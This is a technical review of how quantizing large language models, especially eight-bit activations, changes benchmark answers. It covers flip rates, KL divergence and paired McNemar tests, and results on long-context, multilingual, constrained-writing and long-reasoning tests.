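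Two of Dutta and colleagues' six schemes round activations. One is LLM.int8(), the method of Dettmers and colleagues that keeps outlier channels at 16 bits, and the other is SmoothQuant with a scale for each token. GPTQ W8A16, GPTQ W4A16 and AWQ W4A16 round only weights. The sixth scheme is the four-bit mode of the bitsandbytes library. Dutta and colleagues label it W4A4, but this looks like a mistake. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes a separate 16-bit or 32-bit format for the arithmetic in this mode, and McCormick (2024) explains that the activations stay at 16 bits too, so the results for this scheme are evidence about rounding weights.

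Each cell below gives the change in MMLU accuracy in points, followed by the percentage of questions that flipped.

| Model | 16-bit score | GPTQ W8A16 | LLM.int8() W8A8 | SmoothQuant W8A8 | GPTQ W4A16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.2 | +0.08 / 0.60 | −0.30 / 4.15 | −2.36 / 13.62 | −0.58 / 8.26 |
| Llama 2 13B | 53.5 | +0.07 / 0.43 | −0.10 / 3.35 | −1.34 / 8.65 | −0.14 / 6.49 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.2 | −0.01 / 0.26 | −0.55 / 3.32 | −0.24 / 3.73 | −0.45 / 4.26 |
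| Yi 6B | 63.0 | +0.15 / 1.40 | 0.00 / 3.62 | – | −1.53 / 9.36 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 | +0.03 / 1.05 | +0.05 / 2.51 | – | −1.71 / 7.05 |

Dutta and colleagues sum up the accuracy changes as negligible, at 0 to 2%, while the flips often exceed 5%.

In the W8A16 column, where only the weights are rounded to eight bits, at most 1.4% of answers flipped, while LLM.int8() flipped 2.5 to 4.2%. The two schemes round weights differently, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of rounding activations, but it suggests that most of the flips at eight bits come from the activations. Kübler and colleagues later found a smaller difference on Llama-3.1-8B, with 4.5% of answers flipping at W8A16 and 7.5% at INT8 W8A8. The SmoothQuant column is harder to interpret because those models ran in different software from the others, which by itself flips some answers.

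Flips are more common when the model has to write out a solution. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, Command R+ had exactly the same score, 69.5%, before and after quantization with LLM.int8(), but 12.4% of its results changed. That means 82 of its 1,319 answers went from right to wrong and another 82 went from wrong to right. On TriviaQA, a test of trivia recall, the same method flipped only 2.1% of Llama 2 70B's answers.

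### Why gains nearly match losses

One might expect more answers to change from right to wrong than from wrong to right, because any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a random change to a wrong answer on a four-choice test makes it right only a third of the time.

Dutta and colleagues attribute the near balance to the gap between the probabilities of the model's first and second choices. On MMLU, Llama 2 70B had an average gap of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A disturbance of a given size therefore changes wrong answers more often.

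LLM.int8() changed 3.0% of this model's right answers and 7.2% of its wrong ones. Right answers made up 63.2% of the test, so the changes among them lowered the score by 1.9 points. Wrong answers made up the other 36.8%, and the changes among them came to 2.6% of the test. About half of those changes produced right answers, which added 1.4 points to the score. That share is well above the third expected by chance, presumably because the right answer was often the model's second choice.

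Any small disturbance to a model, not just quantization, can produce nearly balanced flips. When Dutta and colleagues added random noise to the weights of Llama 3 8B, 8.2% of its GSM8K results flipped, but its score fell only from 49.4% to 49.0%. We therefore can't tell from the number of flips whether a model has lost an ability.

### KL divergence

A flip requires the model's preferred answer to change. KL divergence also registers smaller shifts in the probabilities. At each position in a text, it compares the baseline's probability $P(v)$ for every possible next token $v$ with the quantized model's probability $Q(v)$:

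$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \ln \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

The result is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Researchers usually report the average over many positions.

Suppose the baseline gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the quantized model gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.023, and the most probable token stays the same. If the probabilities instead go from 0.46, 0.44 and 0.10 to 0.44, 0.46 and 0.10, the divergence is 0.0009, but the most probable token changes. On a single question, KL divergence can therefore be larger when the answer stays the same than when it flips. Averaged over a whole benchmark, the two measures usually agree. Across the models and schemes that Dutta and colleagues tested on MMLU, the rank correlation between them was 0.98.

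Dutta and colleagues propose reporting both measures alongside accuracy. They reason that people use a quantized model as a replacement for the original, so how much it differs from the original matters as well as its ability.

They also argue that perplexity can hide large changes. In one experiment they added random noise to the log-probabilities of Llama 2 13B, and perplexity stayed at 5.70 even when the noise cut the share of tokens the model predicted correctly from 61% to 22%. This result seems to depend on not rescaling the noisy probabilities to add up to one. If they are rescaled, as a real model's output always is, noise of this kind raises the average log loss by an amount equal to the KL divergence. At the mildest noise level the divergence was 0.20, so perplexity should have risen to about 7.0, which means that it detects random noise better than the experiment suggests.

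### Do models with more flips write worse replies?

Dutta and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, to test whether users would notice a difference. GPT-4 scored the replies out of ten.

| Model | 16-bit | GPTQ W8A16 | LLM.int8() W8A8 | SmoothQuant W8A8 | GPTQ W4A16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.38 | 6.38 | 6.38 | 6.38 | 6.02 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.52 | 6.52 | 6.54 | 6.86 | 6.46 |
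| Llama 2 70B | 7.43 | 7.23 | 7.06 | 7.00 | 6.80 |
| Yi 6B | 6.19 | 6.09 | 5.94 | – | 5.75 |
| Yi 34B | 7.39 | 7.34 | 7.22 | – | 7.16 |

Versions with more flips on MMLU tended to get lower marks (rank correlation −0.75). The marks correlated less strongly with MMLU accuracy (0.36). Dutta and colleagues also read the replies of Llama 2 70B and describe ten of about thirty cases where they saw problems. For example, when asked to turn an earlier reply into a limerick, the LLM.int8() version wrote several stanzas that weren't a limerick.

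This is weak evidence about eight-bit activations. Dutta and colleagues attribute the smaller models' gains to noise in GPT-4's scoring, but that noise must affect the losses too. SmoothQuant raised the 13B model's score by 0.35 and lowered the 70B model's by 0.43. Even W8A16 lowered the 70B model's score by 0.2, although it had flipped only 0.26% of the MMLU answers. They also did not report a second set of replies from the 16-bit model, which might have contained lapses of its own. They acknowledge that their reading was subjective and that flips are only a warning sign and may not lead to visible harm. In the preprint's abstract, they called compressed models significantly worse on MT-Bench, but in the published abstract of *Accuracy is Not All You Need* they limited this claim to models with many flips.

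### The same model, run twice

An unquantized model can give different answers from one run to the next, even when it always chooses the most probable token. Dutta and colleagues nevertheless write that their benchmark results are fully deterministic because their models chose tokens this way.

Kübler and colleagues tested the 16-bit Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on their 25,282-question version of the second Open LLM Leaderboard suite, then repeated the test in four ways that shouldn't affect the answers.

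| Change from the first 16-bit run | Right answers lost | Right answers gained | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same command again) | 163 | 168 | 1.3% |
| One chip instead of eight | 302 | 305 | 2.4% |
| A100 chips instead of H100 | 327 | 363 | 2.7% |
| Different serving software | – | – | 2.8% |

The cause is rounding in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, where the order of addition matters. In BF16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding the two ones first gives 258. Chips normally carry more digits while adding, so the real discrepancies are much smaller, but they build up from layer to layer. The order can depend on the hardware, the software and even which other requests the chip is handling.

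Of the 331 flips in the exact repeat, 328 were on the MATH problems, where 6.6% of the results changed, and three were on IFEval, the only other test in the suite with written answers. There were no flips on the four tests that compare the probabilities of fixed options. A tiny numerical difference rarely reverses a choice between options, but it can change a token at any of hundreds of points in a long solution.

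Reasoning models can vary more. Kübler and colleagues cite work by Yuan and colleagues in which such models' accuracy differed by up to 9% between theoretically identical setups. Kübler and colleagues also ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b twice on GPQA and a set of competition problems, with 24 attempts at every question in each run, and the second run still scored 0.5 points higher.

A flip rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate between two 16-bit runs. On MATH, INT8 W8A8 flipped 15.1% of the 8B model's results. That is a real increase over the 6.6 to 7.4% in the 16-bit runs with full counts, but nearly half as many flips occur without quantization.

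### Testing whether losses outnumber gains

Kübler and colleagues adapt a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It sorts the questions into four groups by whether each version got them right. These are the counts for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and its INT8 W8A8 version:

| | 16-bit wrong | 16-bit right |
|---|---|---|
| **INT8 wrong** | $a$ = 8,328 | $b$ = 485 |
| **INT8 right** | $c$ = 362 | $d$ = 11,107 |

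The total $N$ of 20,282 excludes MATH, because the test program failed to read this model's answers and scored even the baseline near zero.

The baseline's accuracy is $(b+d)/N$ and the INT8 version's is $(c+d)/N$. Subtracting one from the other removes $d$ and leaves a drop of

$$\frac{b-c}{N} = \frac{485-362}{20{,}282} = 0.61 \text{ points}.$$

Only the flips affect the difference. If rounding did no net harm, each of the $n = b + c$ flips would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of getting at least $b$ losses from $n$ such tosses:

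$$p = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{k=b}^{n}\binom{n}{k}.$$

With ten flips and eight losses, for instance, it would be 56/1,024, or 5.5%. The test is one-sided because it looks only for losses.

The INT8 version had flips on 847 questions (4.18%). If losses and gains were equally likely, the expected number of losses would be 423.5, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{847}/2$, or 14.6. The actual number, 485, is 4.2 standard deviations higher. The exact p-value is 0.000013, so chance is a very poor explanation for the drop.

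Treating the two scores as independent would have hidden it. The standard error of the difference would then be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.572 \times 0.428 + 0.565 \times 0.435}{20{,}282}} = 0.49 \text{ points},$$

so a drop of 0.61 points would be only 1.2 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.11. The paired standard error is $\sqrt{847}/20{,}282$, or 0.14 points. It is so much smaller because the two versions agree on nearly 96% of the questions, and those questions add no uncertainty to the difference.

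The loss is mostly on MMLU-Pro, the ten-choice knowledge test, where the model lost 300 right answers and gained 210 (p ≈ 0.00004). On the other four tests together it lost 185 and gained 152, which is much weaker evidence of a loss. Kurtić and colleagues found small INT8 drops on MMLU-Pro for the 70B and 405B versions of Llama-3.1, but could compare only total scores. The INT8 model here comes from the same publisher, Red Hat, so a crude quantization recipe is an unlikely explanation. The result makes it more likely that the earlier drops were real, but it isn't evidence about the larger drops on MATH.

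### Results for the eight-bit formats

The next table gives all the eight-bit results for the two Llama models, with the pooled p-value over all tests. "FP8 cache" means that the weights and the inputs of the linear layers stay at 16 bits, while the KV cache and the attention calculation use FP8.

| Model | Format | Lost | Gained | Flips | Change in points | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | INT8 W8A16 (weight-only) | 577 | 549 | 4.5% | −0.11 | 0.21 |
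| 8B | FP8 W8A8, static | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8B | FP8 W8A8, dynamic | 964 | 952 | 7.6% | −0.05 | 0.40 |
| 8B | INT8 W8A8 | 946 | 941 | 7.5% | −0.02 | 0.46 |
| 8B | FP8 cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | −0.79 | 0.000017 |
| 70B | FP8 W8A8, dynamic | 346 | 306 | 3.2% | −0.20 | 0.063 |
| 70B | INT8 W8A8 | 485 | 362 | 4.2% | −0.61 | 0.000013 |
| 70B | FP8 cache | 453 | 395 | 4.2% | −0.29 | 0.025 |

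At 8B, none of the W8A8 versions had a detectable net loss, although each flipped over 7% of the answers. FP8 W8A8 also had no detectable loss on the 24-billion-weight Mistral Small, where it lost 875 right answers and gained 853. This fits Kurtić and colleagues' description of FP8 as effectively lossless, at least for average accuracy on this suite.

The flip rate would have been a poor guide to the losses. Kübler and colleagues tried two rules of thumb drawn from Dutta and colleagues' wording, which count a model as degraded if its score falls by more than 2 points or if at least 5% of its answers flip. All three W8A8 versions of the 8B model count as degraded under the second rule, although they had no detectable loss, while the 70B INT8 version passes both rules despite a detectable loss. For the 8B model, the static FP8 version and the FP8 cache have nearly the same flip rate, but only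 the cache did net harm.

Using an eight-bit cache with a 16-bit model may reduce accuracy more than using a W8A8 model. On gpt-oss-20b, however, the FP8 cache caused no detectable loss, so the effect doesn't appear in every model.

The same test works on the earlier MMLU results, assuming that Dutta and colleagues used all 14,042 test questions. LLM.int8() lowered Llama 2 70B's accuracy by 0.55 points and flipped 3.32% of its answers, with roughly 272 going from right to wrong and 194 from wrong to right. That drop is 3.6 standard errors. The SmoothQuant losses at 7B and 13B are more than five standard errors, though the different software may have contributed. The drop in accuracy is statistically significant in each of these cases, even though the changes look negligible next to an arbitrary 2% limit. The losses from LLM.int8() on Llama 2 13B and both Yi models, however, are statistically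 indistinguishable from zero.

Running many tests also produces false alarms. Besides the pooled test, Kübler and colleagues use one based on the benchmark with the clearest drop and another that combines the separate p-values. On both, even the 8B model's W8A16 version has a significant loss, with p-values of about 0.013, mainly because it lost 17 right answers on GPQA and gained 4. The loss may be real, but the three W8A8 versions, which also round activations, together lost 73 right answers on GPQA and gained 84. With about a dozen quantized models and three tests each, a few p-values of this size are unsurprising. The p-value for the 70B INT8 model is about a thousand times smaller, too small to explain this way.

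### When the losses and gains balance

A non-significant result doesn't prove that two models are equally good. For FP8 at 70B, the measured drop was 0.20 points, with a standard error of 0.13. If the true drop were exactly 0.20 points, a test of this size would miss it about half the time. It is more useful to report how large a drop the data exclude. At the usual one-sided 95% level, the counts exclude drops of more than about 0.4 points for FP8 at 70B and about 0.3 points for the three W8A8 versions at 8B. Someone who decided beforehand to tolerate a drop of half a point could accept all four, but no finite number of questions could show that there was no loss at all.

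An overall balance can also hide opposite changes in different subjects. The 8B model's INT8 version lost 946 right answers and gained 941. On MATH it lost 400 and gained 357, while on MMLU-Pro and BBH together it lost 473 and gained 518. The MATH loss has a p-value of about 0.06, so it could be chance. But all four eight-bit versions of this model, including the weight-only one (W8A16), scored between 44.3% and 44.7% on MATH, and all five 16-bit runs scored between 44.9% and 45.3%. The pooled result may therefore miss a loss of around half a point in written mathematics. If there is such a loss, quantizing the activations isn't clearly the cause, because the W8A16 version did no better than the others.

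Whether the remaining flips matter depends partly on which questions they affect. Kübler and colleagues had the 16-bit 8B model write out its answers to MMLU-Pro ten times with a little randomness. On 5,604 of the 12,032 questions, it was either right all ten times or wrong all ten times. The FP8 cache flipped 1,864 results, and about 89% of those flips were on questions where the 16-bit model had been inconsistent. For W4A16, which rounds only weights, the figure was 86%. Most flips therefore changed answers the model was already unsure of. The other 11% of the FP8 cache's flips are harder to dismiss, since the 16-bit model had been consistent on those questions. The study doesn't report comparable figures for W8A8.

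Dutta and colleagues' case is strongest for users who need the same answers as before. A hospital that has checked a model's replies to a thousand typical queries can't assume those checks still hold after a switch to W8A8, even if the average quality is the same. A program adjusted to handle one model's mistakes may fail when a different model makes different ones. But these users have a problem with 16-bit models too, since moving to different chips flipped 2.7% of the answers. Balanced flips don't matter to someone who only cares how often the model is right, as long as the benchmark resembles the work the model will do.

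### Divergence as a substitute for benchmarks

Measuring KL divergence requires only ordinary text and far less computation than running a benchmark suite, so people often use it to choose between quantized versions of a model. Several papers from 2026 test how well this works. They mainly change the weights and leave activations at 16 bits, so their results are better evidence about KL divergence as a measure than about activation quantization.

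*Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 weight-only quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model. Across all versions, higher divergence went with lower benchmark scores (rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86, respectively). Most of that correlation came from obviously damaged versions. Among versions close to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither significant. Perplexity and the share of matching top tokens predicted scores no better.

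Nikolić and colleagues found that KL divergence predicts the number of flips ($b + c$ in the McNemar test) much better than the net loss ($b - c$). Its rank correlation with the number of flips was 0.94 among the near-original Qwen versions. Yet on coding problems that only one of two versions solved, the version with the lower divergence on that problem was the one that solved it less than half the time. Since most W8A8 models are also close to their originals, a low KL divergence is probably a good sign that few answers have changed, but a poor way to rank two good versions.

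In a related experiment, *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) added increasing noise to weights. Accuracy held steady until the divergence reached 0.01, then fell roughly linearly. This fits the finding of Nikolić and colleagues, since divergence can predict accuracy only where accuracy has begun to fall.

*Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure, the share of probability that would have to move between tokens to turn one model's predictions into the other's. Two weight-only four-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.1% and 32.2% on MMLU, but matching the original's predictions would require moving 22% of the probability for the first and 5.5% for the second. Qamar and colleagues note that this measures faithfulness to the original and doesn't establish which version is more often correct.

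Some published figures overstate how many answers change. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, report that Mistral 7B and a weight-only quantized version of it were both right on 68.2% of the ARC questions, and conclude that the other 31.8% of decisions flipped. But that 31.8% includes every question both versions got wrong. Given their accuracies of 80.8% and 71.0%, the true figure is 15.4%. Even this is doubtful, because accuracy fell by ten points at eight bits and then barely changed down to four, which suggests that they tested the original model under different conditions.

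The KL calculation can go wrong for good eight-bit models because their divergence from the original is tiny. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) tested the KL function in PyTorch, the software library most researchers use, on a small Qwen model. With 16-bit arithmetic and the default settings, the function reported between 0 and 58% of the true divergence for an eight-bit copy, depending only on how many rows of data it received at once. The average had become too small for the 16-bit format to represent. A reported divergence of zero may therefore be a rounding error.

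Flips may be useful even when they don't indicate damage. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) examines whether disagreement between quantized copies of a small model can flag individual wrong answers. Dutta and colleagues' results give some reason to think it can, since LLM.int8() changed Llama 2 70B's wrong answers more than twice as often as its right ones.

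## Tests of abilities the standard suites leave out: long inputs, other languages, constraints and long reasoning

Researchers have looked for damage that the standard suites can't detect by testing quantized models with inputs as long as a novel, prompts in up to 26 languages, stories with dozens of requirements, and competition problems that take thousands of tokens to solve. Four-bit models showed large losses on some of these tests. With eight-bit activations, the losses are small and scattered, and they seem to depend more on how engineers rounded the model than on which ability is tested.

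### Long inputs

Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested Llama-3.1 at 8B and 70B and Qwen-2.5 at 7B, 32B and 72B on about 9,700 examples. They compared each 16-bit model with five quantized versions. Only one of these, FP8 W8A8 with dynamic scales, rounds the activations. The other four quantize only the weights, one to 8 bits (W8A16) and three to 4 bits (W4A16).

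Two of their tests measure retrieval. In RULER, the model has to find items hidden in a long English text. ONERULER has similar tasks in 26 languages, and sometimes the requested item isn't in the text. The table shows the ratio of the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) in FP8 to the odds in the 16-bit model. A ratio below 1 means that FP8 did worse.

| Input length in tokens | RULER, odds ratio | Corrected p | ONERULER, odds ratio | Corrected p |
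|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.23 | <0.001 | 1.12 | 0.10 |
| 64,000 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| 128,000 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The 0.23 is less alarming than it looks because it comes from the easiest condition, where the 16-bit models hardly ever fail. The published standard errors imply that the five models together gave roughly a dozen wrong answers out of 1,500 before rounding and about 40 after, a loss of about two percentage points.

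At 128,000 tokens, an odds ratio of 0.80 would lower a typical model's accuracy on RULER from about 60% to 55%. Neither that loss nor FP8's loss on RULER as a whole (p = 0.07) is statistically significant, but only because Mekala and colleagues use a strict correction for multiple comparisons. It covers all 15 pairings of the six versions, including pairings of one weight-only version with another. Correcting only for the five comparisons with the baseline would lower the p-value for RULER as a whole to about 0.02.

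So RULER alone would leave some doubt about FP8, but ONERULER removes most of it. ONERULER has nearly nine times as many examples, and FP8 models do as well on it as the 16-bit models, even at 128,000 tokens. The confidence interval for the ONERULER results rules out an overall drop of more than about half a point. Kurtić and colleagues also found that FP8 lowered RULER scores by at most 0.3 points in their two Llama models. In the newer tests, Qwen-2.5 32B in FP8 was the only eight-bit model to lose 3% or more on RULER's longer inputs.

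A third test, NoCha, gives the model a whole novel and two similar claims about it, one true and one false. The model gets credit only if it judges both correctly. FP8 models scored slightly higher than the 16-bit models, but this is only weakly reassuring because the 16-bit models scored about 30% and guessing earns 25%. The large eight-bit loss on NoCha was in Llama-3.1 70B, which lost 11.1 points when only its weights were quantized (W8A16). The unusual weights that Qin found in this model may be the cause.

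Four-bit weights with 16-bit activations hurt performance on long inputs far more than FP8 did. Retrieval scores at 128,000 tokens fell by an average of 23 points in the worst four-bit format, and Llama-3.1 70B lost 59 points on ONERULER.

Mekala and colleagues give the average loss over all their tests as 0.2% for FP8 and 0.8% for the W8A16 version in one place, but swap the two figures in another. Their statistical tables contain odds ratios, not percentages, so they don't settle which is right. FP8 does worse than W8A16 on two of the five tests and better on three. Both averages are small, and they don't show that FP8 clearly did worse than its baseline on one test.

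### Stories with many requirements

In the CS4 test, the model writes a short story that must satisfy 7, 23 or 39 requirements, such as giving the main character a certain way of coping with stress. GPT-4o checks the requirements one by one. The share of requirements satisfied was 1.8 points lower for the FP8 models than for the 16-bit models (p < 0.001).

According to the fitted statistical model, FP8 lowered the share of requirements that a typical language model satisfied by 0.2 points with 7 requirements per story (from 92.7% to 92.5%), 2.7 points with 23 (from 85.7% to 83.0%) and 2.4 points with 39 (from 79.3% to 76.9%). These figures only partly support Mekala and colleagues' conclusion that FP8 declines more as the requirements increase, because the loss is no larger at 39 than at 23 and the differences between levels aren't significant. With 7 requirements per story, there were also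 too few checks to detect a loss of two points.

If the loss is real, quantizing the activations is the likely cause. Two of the three W4A16 versions scored slightly above the baseline, even though their weights are much coarser than FP8's, and the W8A16 version lost only 0.3 points. But the third W4A16 version lost 1.0 point, so rounding weights can also cause a loss on this test.

The p-value is doubtful because the analysis treats each requirement as a separate trial. A story that goes off course can break several at once, so the real uncertainty is larger. GPT-4o also misjudges some requirements (it agreed with a human reader on 91 to 96% of them in a sample of 21 stories), but its errors should affect both versions about equally. Kurtić and colleagues found no consistent FP8 loss on IFEval, which also tests whether models follow instructions. The CS4 test needs repeating with several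 stories per prompt before anyone can conclude that FP8 weakens this ability.

FP8 did no harm in the other writing test, where the models wrote biographies of 100 people and a program checked the claims against search results. The score rose by 0.8 points with FP8, which is not significant. Llama-3.1 70B made no checkable claims in 30% of its biographies with FP8, compared with 29% at 16 bits.

Both writing tests are a mild trial of whether errors build up, since the texts usually ran to only 250 to 650 tokens.

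### Other languages

ONERULER shows no language gap for FP8. The odds ratio was 1.13 in English, 1.02 in other widely used languages and 0.99 in the four with the fewest Wikipedia articles (Hindi, Sesotho, Swahili and Tamil). None differs significantly from 1. But finding a hidden item is a narrow skill, and FP8 could make a model's Korean writing worse without affecting its ability to do this.

In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024) quantized Cohere's Command R and Command R+ (35B and 103B) and had native speakers compare pairs of replies, one from the 16-bit model and one from a quantized version. In their best-known result, scores on automatic tests fell by 0.3% in French and 1.7% in Japanese, while human ratings fell by 16.6% and 16.0%. That result came from a W4A16 model, whose activations were not quantized.

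They did collect human ratings for one version with rounded activations, an INT8 W8A8 model made with SmoothQuant. The table shows how the 103B model's results changed in languages other than English. The automatic column averages results across up to nine languages, and the human columns average results across French, Spanish, Japanese and Korean.

| Format | Automatic tests | Human ratings, harder prompts | Human ratings, easier prompts |
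|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 W8A16 | −0.2% | −2.8% | +1.8% |
| INT8 W8A8, SmoothQuant | −0.5% | −3.7% | −4.8% |
| INT4 W4A16 | −0.9% | −10.5% | −4.1% |

The human and automatic columns use different scales. An automatic change of −1% means a score fell by a hundredth. The human figure is the difference between the quantized model's win rate and 50%, divided by 50%, so a "16.6% drop" means the quantized model won 41.7% of the comparisons instead of half. Nobody knows what win rate a 1% loss in test accuracy should produce, so the gap between the columns can't show by itself that automatic tests underestimate the damage.

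The human ratings are also noisy. With 150 prompts per set in each language, the standard error is about 8% on this scale. Korean readers, for instance, marked down the W8A16 model by 12.0% on the harder prompts, although its automatic scores had hardly changed. The standard error for an average over four languages is about 4%, so both W8A8 results could easily be due to chance.

French is the exception worth following up. Readers rated the W8A8 model 9.4% and 7.4% lower on the two sets, and GPT-4, judging the same replies, rated it 18.4% and 15.3% lower. The automatic French scores fell by only about 0.1%. Together, the GPT-4 drops are nearly three standard errors from zero, but that overstates their significance because French was singled out as the worst of the four languages on GPT-4's ratings. In English, readers slightly preferred the quantized model.

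#### A direct comparison of W8A16 and W8A8

Marchisio and colleagues also made one of the few direct comparisons between W8A16 and W8A8. Both use one scale per column of weights, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of quantizing the activations. The W8A8 models in this table don't use SmoothQuant.

| Model and test | 16-bit | W8A16 | W8A8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103B, MMLU in nine other languages | 66.7 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
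| 103B, MMLU in English | 75.7 | 75.7 | 75.2 |
| 103B, school arithmetic in five other languages | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.8 |
| 35B, MMLU in nine other languages | 59.4 | 59.3 | 59.3 |
| 35B, school arithmetic in five other languages | 49.8 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| 35B, school arithmetic in English | 58.5 | 58.3 | 58.5 |

Rounding the activations lowered the 103B model's score on translated MMLU by 1.1 points. The score fell in all nine languages, and each version of the test has over 14,000 questions, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. SmoothQuant brought the score back up to 66.3.

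Rounding the 35B model's activations lowered its arithmetic score by 2.3 points, with drops in all five non-English languages but not in English. This result is less certain because the test has only 250 problems per language, and they are the same problems in every language. The average over all the tests hides the loss, because the 35B W8A8 model improved at translation and at replying in the language the user asked for, and so scored 0.2% higher overall than the 16-bit one.

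These losses don't appear in every multilingual model. Marchisio and colleagues also tested Cohere's Aya 23 models in up to 23 languages with LLM.int8(), which rounds all activations except the outliers. They label these versions W8, which makes it look as if only the weights were quantized. The average score outside English rose by 0.1% for the 35B model and 0.3% for the 8B model.

The study's general finding that quantization harms performance more in languages with non-Latin scripts also comes mostly from models with four-bit weights. In the 103B W8A8 model without SmoothQuant, performance fell by 0.7% in Latin-script languages and 1.0% in the others.

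### Long reasoning

Reasoning models are a harder test of how errors build up, because their answers to difficult problems run to over 10,000 tokens. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* tests six models from the R1-Distill series and QwQ-32B, which its developers trained mainly by reinforcement learning. The benchmarks are AIME-120 (120 competition problems), MATH-500, GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench (programming).

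The researchers rounded the KV cache as well as the weights and activations. The formats are W8A8KV8 and W4A4KV4, where the last number is the number of bits per cache value. They used SmoothQuant, QuaRot and a newer method, FlatQuant, which learns a separate transformation for each layer to even out the outliers. All three use integers. The next table gives the change in the five-test average, in points, at eight bits.

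| Model | BF16 average | SmoothQuant | QuaRot | FlatQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 48.72 | −4.43 | +0.96 | −0.41 |
| Qwen-7B | 63.30 | −1.30 | – | +0.88 |
| Llama-8B | 59.70 | −0.56 | +0.81 | −0.08 |
| Qwen-14B | 71.88 | +1.03 | −0.23 | −1.28 |
| Qwen-32B | 74.49 | −1.57 | +0.64 | +0.05 |
| QwQ-32B | 78.02 | +0.49 | +1.21 | +0.18 |
| Llama-70B | 74.08 | −0.13 | −0.63 | +0.36 |

The researchers call eight bits lossless because the best method for each model came within a point of the baseline. Picking the best of three noisy results biases the result in favor of eight bits, but the conclusion still holds when each of two methods is judged alone. FlatQuant's average difference from the baseline is −0.04 points over the seven models, and QuaRot's is +0.46 over six.

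SmoothQuant loses 0.92 points on average, mostly because of the 1.5B model. The researchers quantized that model with SmoothQuant twice more, using different calibration texts, and still measured losses of 2.6 and 1.8 points. Its MATH-500 score fell from 84.4 to 79.8 both times. Kurtić and colleagues had also measured their largest INT8 loss on reasoning tests in this model. So a small reasoning model can lose some accuracy at eight bits, although the other two methods avoided nearly all of the loss.

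At four bits, even FlatQuant, usually the best method, caused clear losses. These are again changes in points.

| Model, W4A4KV4 | Average of five tests | AIME-120 | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | −10.33 | −11.67 | −19.60 | −5.99 |
| Qwen-7B | −10.36 | −20.00 | −11.80 | −0.60 |
| Llama-8B | −5.81 | −11.67 | −3.00 | −2.96 |
| Qwen-14B | −4.46 | −8.33 | −1.20 | −0.46 |
| Qwen-32B | −2.33 | −4.17 | −1.40 | 0.00 |
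| QwQ-32B | −0.84 | −1.67 | +0.20 | −0.76 |
| Llama-70B | −3.42 | −8.33 | −0.60 | −0.38 |

One AIME problem is worth 0.83 points, so the 32B Qwen's drop is only five problems. The pattern across all the models is much stronger evidence. Together, the six larger ones solved 395 AIME problems at 16 bits, 403 with FlatQuant at eight bits and 330 with FlatQuant at four bits.

Larger models tend to lose less, though the 70B Llama lost more than either 32B model. The quantization method matters at least as much as size. Plain rounding to MXFP4 lowered the seven models' average scores by between 12 and 60 points. At four bits, the 70B Llama lost 30 points with QuaRot but only 3.4 with FlatQuant.

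*PhaseQuant* (2026) also reports a severe loss in the 1.5B model, whose AIME-120 score fell from 21.67 to 10.00 at W4A4KV4, or from 26 problems solved to 12. The earlier study reports the same two scores for the same method, so *PhaseQuant* is probably quoting that measurement, not replicating it.

*PhaseQuant* attributes the loss to errors in the activations, but the KV cache may be partly responsible. The 1.5B and 7B Qwen models have very large outliers in the layers that fill the cache. In the earlier study, rounding only the cache to four bits with QuaRot cut the 1.5B model's average from 48.7 to 2.5 and the 7B model's from 63.3 to 6.3. A method designed for such outliers kept the loss below two points, so the cache may not explain all of the damage under FlatQuant. Still, those two rows don't show the effect of four-bit activations alone.

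The other models are better evidence, and in some of them quantizing the activations may account for little of the loss. The 70B Llama lost 2.6 to 3.3 points with only the weights at four bits, and 3.4 with the activations and cache at four bits too. The 14B Qwen lost 1.6 to 1.9 points with only the weights at four bits, and 4.5 with all three. This comparison is rough, because the weight-only versions had finer quantization scales.

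*CodeQuant2* (2026) gives more direct evidence from three newer reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B. With weights kept at four bits, the models did better on most tasks with eight-bit activations than with four-bit ones. Reducing activations from eight to four bits therefore weakens reasoning, separately from any loss caused by quantizing the weights.

### Difficulty, length or language

Among the four-bit reasoning models, problem difficulty best predicts where a loss will appear. All seven lost a larger share of their score on AIME than on GSM8K. On MATH-500, the 14B model at W4A4KV4 did about as well as the original overall but lost more than two points on the hardest of the five levels.

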